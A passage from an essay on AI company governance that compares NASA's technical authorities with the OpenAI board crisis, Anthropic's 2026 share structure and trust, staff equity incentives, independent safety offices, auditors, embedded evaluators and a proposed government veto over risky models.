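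- **20 November:** About 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman came back. One of them was Ilya Sutskever, a director who had helped to remove him.

Altman was soon chief executive again, and all but one of the directors who had removed him left the board.

The board had the legal right to do what it did. During the dispute, OpenAI's chief strategy officer told the directors that it could not be their duty to let the company die. One director replied that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission. That may have been true in principle, but the staff could have continued the same work at Microsoft, where the nonprofit had no authority, leaving the board in control of a company with almost no employees.

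An AI company depends on its staff much more than NASA did, because NASA's engineers could not have taken the shuttle to another employer. An AI company's staff therefore have an informal power to overrule its board by threatening to leave together.

The crisis is weaker evidence about a dispute over one model. Safety seems to have been only part of the board's reason for removing Altman. The board said publicly that he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors, who reportedly learned of ChatGPT's release only afterward. Staff had to choose between a popular chief executive and directors who had given them little explanation.

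A three-week release delay backed by published test results requires much less of them. OpenAI's staff did not revolt when the company postponed GPT-6 Astra or cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, although its leaders apparently supported both decisions. An overseer who often uses a limited power and explains each use probably has a better chance of keeping it than one who saves an enormous power for an emergency.

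Fried and Reiter are more pessimistic, arguing that overseers who answer to nobody can hurt investors and also defeat their own purpose. In their view, this happened at OpenAI, where the directors who cared most about safety lost their seats and safety-minded researchers later left. Gioino (2026), in *Harvard Law*, notes that neither Sutskever nor Mira Murati, briefly interim chief executive during the crisis, copied OpenAI's structure when founding their own companies.

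### What Anthropic's shareholders can change

Anthropic, by contrast, gave share buyers almost no control when it listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The sale raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed for investors before the sale, describes five classes of share.

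| Class | Who holds it? | What can they vote on? | Does it carry a financial stake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | The public, the co-founders and other investors | Most matters, with at most 49.9% of the vote | Yes |
| **E** | Employees other than the co-founders | A few limited matters | No |
| **F** | A company owned by the seven co-founders | Most matters, with 50.1% of the vote | No |
| **N** | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
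| **T** | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Who fills a majority of the board's seats | No |

Anthropic warned investors that holders of Class A shares "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes exceptions. If most of the co-founders cannot agree on how to cast their Class F vote, it follows the public's vote. The Class F share disappears if the company that owns it has fewer than three co-founders for 90 days. Even then, the trust would choose most of the directors.

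If Anthropic's board protected a technical authority, public shareholders could not vote the directors out for it. This is an advantage over an ordinary listed company, where investors who disliked repeated delays could replace the board.

The trust itself is less secure. Before the listing, a large majority of investors could dismiss the trustees, a power Fried and Reiter call a "kill switch". Anthropic never published the full details. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), an October 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, found no such power in the company's charter and concluded that it must be in the trust's private agreement. Under the new structure, the founders and employees can overrule the trust if they act together, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the filing by a writer on AI.

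OpenAI's chief executive and staff had to threaten to leave in 2023 before they could defeat the board, but Anthropic's chief executive and staff seem to have a formal way to defeat the trust. That arrangement is a little like letting NASA's Administrator and employees vote jointly to remove the inspector general.

There is a case for some power of this kind. Fried told Gioino that the earlier kill switch made Anthropic's arrangement workable, because trustees who might lose their jobs would push the company, but not too far. Such a power would also protect the company from trustees who became reckless or incompetent. But a director who wanted to block a dangerous model might also back down for fear of losing the job, and nobody outside the company would know.

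### What a delay costs the staff

Most of the people who could object to a release at Anthropic would lose money if the objection hurt the share price. At the listing price of $83, the shares tied to staff options and stock awards were worth about $232.5 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026). Anthropic had about 5,300 employees, so the average was $43.9 million each, before tax and the cost of exercising the options. A typical employee probably has less, because early hires own so much. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee…*, put at least 400 employees at $100 million or more.

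If news of a delayed model cut the share price by 4%, someone with the average stake would lose almost $1.8 million on paper. NASA engineers who delay a launch may annoy their colleagues, but their savings do not depend on the launch date.

Shares can also make people more careful. A disaster could destroy the company's value, so a long-term owner has a reason to prevent one. And employees who have already sold enough shares to retire can risk making enemies. *'An important barometer for investors' AI appetite'* (Dina, 2026) reported that staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading, which would have given someone with the average stake more than $4 million before tax and other costs.

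But the incentive to be careful is too weak when a model threatens people outside the company. If an attacker used the model to kill thousands of people, an employee could lose at most the value of their shares, whereas delaying the release would cost them money right away.

A company could limit its technical authority's financial stake in a release by paying the engineers in cash, or by letting them swap their shares for a fund that owns thousands of companies. Anthropic already does something similar with its trustees, who have no financial stake in the company. Recruitment would be difficult, because few engineers would take the job if they might earn $40 million in another role at the company. The company could match the expected value of its share awards in cash, which would be expensive but would show how much it valued independent opinions.

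### Competition and the need for money

Investors without votes can still influence a company that needs their money. Mowshowitz calculates from the filing that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand and had committed roughly $800 billion to computing power. Even if the company had kept every dollar raised in the listing, its cash would have covered only about a quarter of those commitments. Most of the rest will have to come from sales or new investors, and a long pause in releases would make it harder to raise money from either.

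Some investors may demand better terms because of a company's mission. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some could discount Anthropic's stock because it is a public benefit corporation. Fried told Gioino that OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to relax their 2025 conditions if its structure made a stock market listing difficult. If they agreed, the company's need for money would have led to a change in the rules without an investor vote.

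Competition adds to the pressure. By Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic told investors that it would lose to rivals unless it managed to speed up its own AI research with AI. It also made clear that it would slow down only if the whole industry did. An engineer who wanted to hold back a model used for that research would be challenging the company's core business plan.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) of "a race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives". But he thinks competition can also improve safety. When recruits choose Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He reports in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that after a few recruits do this, other companies become much more interested in the practice.

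This could help technical authority spread, since good safety engineers would presumably rather work where managers cannot ignore them. The effect is strongest for practices that are a small burden compared with the value of a talented recruit. A company might copy a rival's dissent procedure to attract staff, then hesitate to let it delay an important model by two months.

### The power to dismiss

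Rules that protect an overseer from dismissal are only as strong as the rules for changing them. Fried and Reiter describe what happened at Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream company that Unilever bought in 2000. Unilever agreed to a board of independent directors who chose their own successors and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. The arrangement lasted about two decades, until the directors decided to end sales in Israel over Unilever's objections. Unilever then gave the Israeli licensee the permanent right to sell the ice cream there.

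The directors kept their seats until late 2025. By then a company spun off from Unilever owned the brand, and it changed the bylaws to impose a nine-year term limit that counted past service. That made the chair and two other directors ineligible, and the rest resigned instead of signing the owner's code of conduct. The former directors are challenging the changes in court and may win, but they are off the board in the meantime.

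An AI company could remove a troublesome technical authority in a similar way. Without firing anyone for objecting, it could shorten the person's term, merge their department with another, or move release decisions to a new committee. To prevent this, the company could write the authority's existence, budget and terms of office into its charter, and require an outside body's consent to change them. OpenAI's nonprofit or Anthropic's trust could serve as that body. However, Altman selected OpenAI's current board, according to Fried, and nearly every director of the nonprofit also sits on the company's board.

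### Whom would the authority represent?

Astronauts know their job is dangerous, must consent to the risk, and can question the engineers who assessed it. Most people an AI model could harm have had no chance to consent or to question anyone, and a notice in the model's terms of use would not give them one.

People who live near a rocket's path are in a more similar position, since nobody asks each of them for permission. US rules for commercial launches limit expected public casualties to one per 10,000 launches. The government decides how much risk is acceptable, and engineers work out whether a particular rocket stays within the limit. AI has no comparable legal limit, so a company's technical authority would have to estimate the risk and also help decide how much of it the public should bear.

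Engineers have no special right to make that decision. Fried and Reiter call people in this position "agents without principals" because they act for a society that did not choose them and cannot replace them. An engineer who claimed to speak for humanity could block a useful medical tool out of personal fear, or approve a dangerous model because they expected it to cure diseases.

It would be better to give the authority the narrower job of representing the company's technical requirements and the true state of the evidence, as NASA's technical authorities are supposed to represent the engineering community's judgement. Someone else would then have to represent the public when the company sets the requirements. Anthropic's trustees are one attempt at this. They include a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, a Harvard physicist and the heads of a health charity and a national security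 think tank. Mowshowitz describes the trust as a good governance body but not an AI safety body. If he is right, it is better suited to deciding what risks are acceptable than to checking whether a test was any good, so the trust and the authority's engineers would need each other.

The law helps the public only indirectly. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct materially affects. But in Delaware, where the company is incorporated, only shareholders can sue to enforce that requirement.

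### A safety office modelled on the Federal Reserve

*What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024) argues that a board alone cannot protect the public, because it depends on information from people the chief executive controls. Caputo wants companies to also insulate their safety staff from the chief executive, using US independent agencies as a model. The President cannot dismiss the Federal Reserve's governors without cause, and they serve staggered 14-year terms, so no single President can quickly replace them all. The Federal Reserve also funds itself with interest on securities it owns.

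Caputo proposes three similar protections for OpenAI's safety staff:

- The board would have to approve their appointments.
- Leadership could not dismiss them freely.
- The company would set aside money for their work that did not depend on its growth.

These protections would fix much of the weakness of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, whose members are appointed by leadership for one-year terms. The separate fund is especially useful, because staff could object without endangering the source of their pay. But Caputo also wanted to protect OpenAI's Preparedness team, and a promise not to dismiss its members would not have stopped the company from dissolving the team in 2026.

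Caputo admits that an independent office would slow decisions and use resources that could go towards AI's benefits. A protected official can also be wrong, lazy or hard to work with, and a fast-growing company might be unable to remove them for years. US courts have become more hostile to independent agencies for partly similar reasons. Caputo answers that a President at least serves the public, whereas a company's pursuit of profit can conflict with the public good, so independence is easier to justify inside an AI company than inside government. He still thinks outside regulation is necessary.

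Long terms also suit central banking better than AI. An expert appointed in 2012 to a 14-year term would have started before modern language models existed. Terms of four or five years, with dismissal only for misconduct or incompetence, would last longer than most disputes but end before the appointee's expertise became outdated.

### Auditors and embedded evaluators

Many large companies have internal auditors who report to a committee of the board instead of to the managers they check. An AI company could ask such a team to check whether every waiver had the right signatures, whether dissenters had received answers, and whether any test results had gone missing before a release. Auditors could do this without being able to judge the model. But they could also approve a fully documented process that relied on a useless test. They would also still be employees, perhaps with shares in the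 company.

Outside auditors are less dependent on the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) recommends that they examine how a company makes safety decisions, including decisions about models it uses only internally. Auditors would be able to read governance records and interview staff. NASA learned how isolated some people had felt during the Starliner flight only through interviews after it was over. An auditor could interview an AI company's engineers about such problems before a release.

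Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. The first is the best current practice. The second relies less on a company's own statements, and they recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading companies. At the fourth, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do this in practice. They warn that an auditor's conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks because AI systems change often.

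The usual objection is that auditors please the companies that pay them. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose financial ties, stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor, and impose a waiting period before anyone moves between auditing and the industry. They also propose a body that supervises auditors and can withdraw their accreditation. These measures would reduce the problem but not remove it while companies still choose and pay their auditors, so Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors.

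Amodei wants companies to go further and accept embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access like an employee's. Anthropic has voluntarily committed to this and begun working with some evaluators. Embedded evaluators could see a model during training and hear arguments that never reach a formal report, while outside testers often get only a few days with a finished model. A researcher whose manager had dismissed a concern could also raise it with an evaluator.

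Evaluators' independence would depend on details such as who appoints them, who can remove them and what they may publish. An evaluator whom Anthropic could exclude at will would be in a weaker position than NASA's inspector general. One who stayed for years might also start to think like Anthropic's staff. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at power plants and limits how long each can stay at the same plant. AI evaluators could follow a similar rule.

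### Should a government be able to block a model?

Amodei's November essay proposes a law that would require embedded evaluators, risk assessments and outside testing. The law would also let the government block risky training and make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei does not support a general pause.

A government power to block releases would help a company's technical authority in a way that no internal reform can. Today, an engineer who recommends a delay must consider that competitors may go ahead. If the law required the same delay from everyone, competition would be a much weaker reason not to delay. Fried and Reiter similarly argue that if only one or two companies have mission-minded boards, others will rush to take the profitable opportunities those companies give up.

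Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a leading company wants rules that would protect it from competition. Established companies can afford evaluators and lawyers more easily than new ones can, and slower progress might preserve their lead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that commercial incentives make AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei asked for the race to slow down. He doubts that the industry should be trusted to police itself.

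Anthropic could benefit from the law even if Amodei is sincere. A 60-day wait that applied only to the strongest models would hurt the leading company most, because its competitors could use the time to catch up. According to Karpf, Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably to Amodei's September essay, so the plan is less likely to help only Anthropic, though it could still help the largest companies as a group. Congress could reduce the danger by exempting smaller developers and by preventing companies from choosing their own evaluators.

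Some arguments against a government veto are stronger than the charge of capture. Officials may lack the expertise to judge a new model, or take months to do it. They might block too much, because they would be blamed for a disaster they allowed but get little blame for delaying a useful medicine. A President could use the power to punish a company that criticised the government. A US veto also would not bind developers in other countries, which is one of Amodei's reasons for opposing a general pause.

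NASA also faced pressure to launch Challenger and Columbia, even though it was publicly owned and had no shareholders. But NASA operated the shuttle as well as judging its safety, whereas a regulator that built no models would have no release date to meet. A limited veto is probably the best answer to the other objections. Officials would have to give written reasons within a fixed time, use the veto only for dangers that could kill many people, and defend it in court if the company appealed. Political abuse of the veto would still be slow to correct, but a company with an unsafe model can do irreversible harm.

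### When both lines share a culture

Giving engineers a separate reporting line may achieve little if they think like the managers they check. Vaughan found that engineers helped to normalise the shuttle's O-ring damage, and moving them to another department would not have made them more alarmed by it.

AI companies may be even more uniform than NASA. Amodei says many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of its reputation for responsible practices, so they probably care more about safety than most engineers do. But he also argues that a careful company can improve the industry more if it leads, and staff who agree with him may see a risky release as good for safety in the long run. Some people at NASA had a similar reason to push for Starliner, since a second capsule would make crews safer. An engineer who resists a manager's demand for profit may find it much harder to resist an argument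 based on their own values. Sutskever's signature on the 2023 letter shows how hard it can be to oppose nearly all of one's colleagues, even for a director who had just used his power against the chief executive.

However, a reporting line can change what people do without changing how they think. Bryan O'Connor, NASA's safety chief, deferred to the shuttle's managers over the Columbia pictures in 2003, but voted against launching Discovery in 2006, when a formal review asked for his own position. He had spent those years in the same agency, among many of the same people. The loss of Columbia must have made him more cautious too, so procedure doesn't explain all of the change, but a required vote made it much harder to leave the judgement to someone else.

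That helps only with dangers that somebody has noticed. O'Connor could vote against the ice-frost ramps because engineers had already rated the hazard. Before Columbia, though, NASA had treated falling foam as routine for years. An AI company with a strong technical authority would still need outsiders to look for dangers its staff have stopped noticing. Embedded evaluators could ask engineers which warnings they no longer investigate and report the answers directly to the board.
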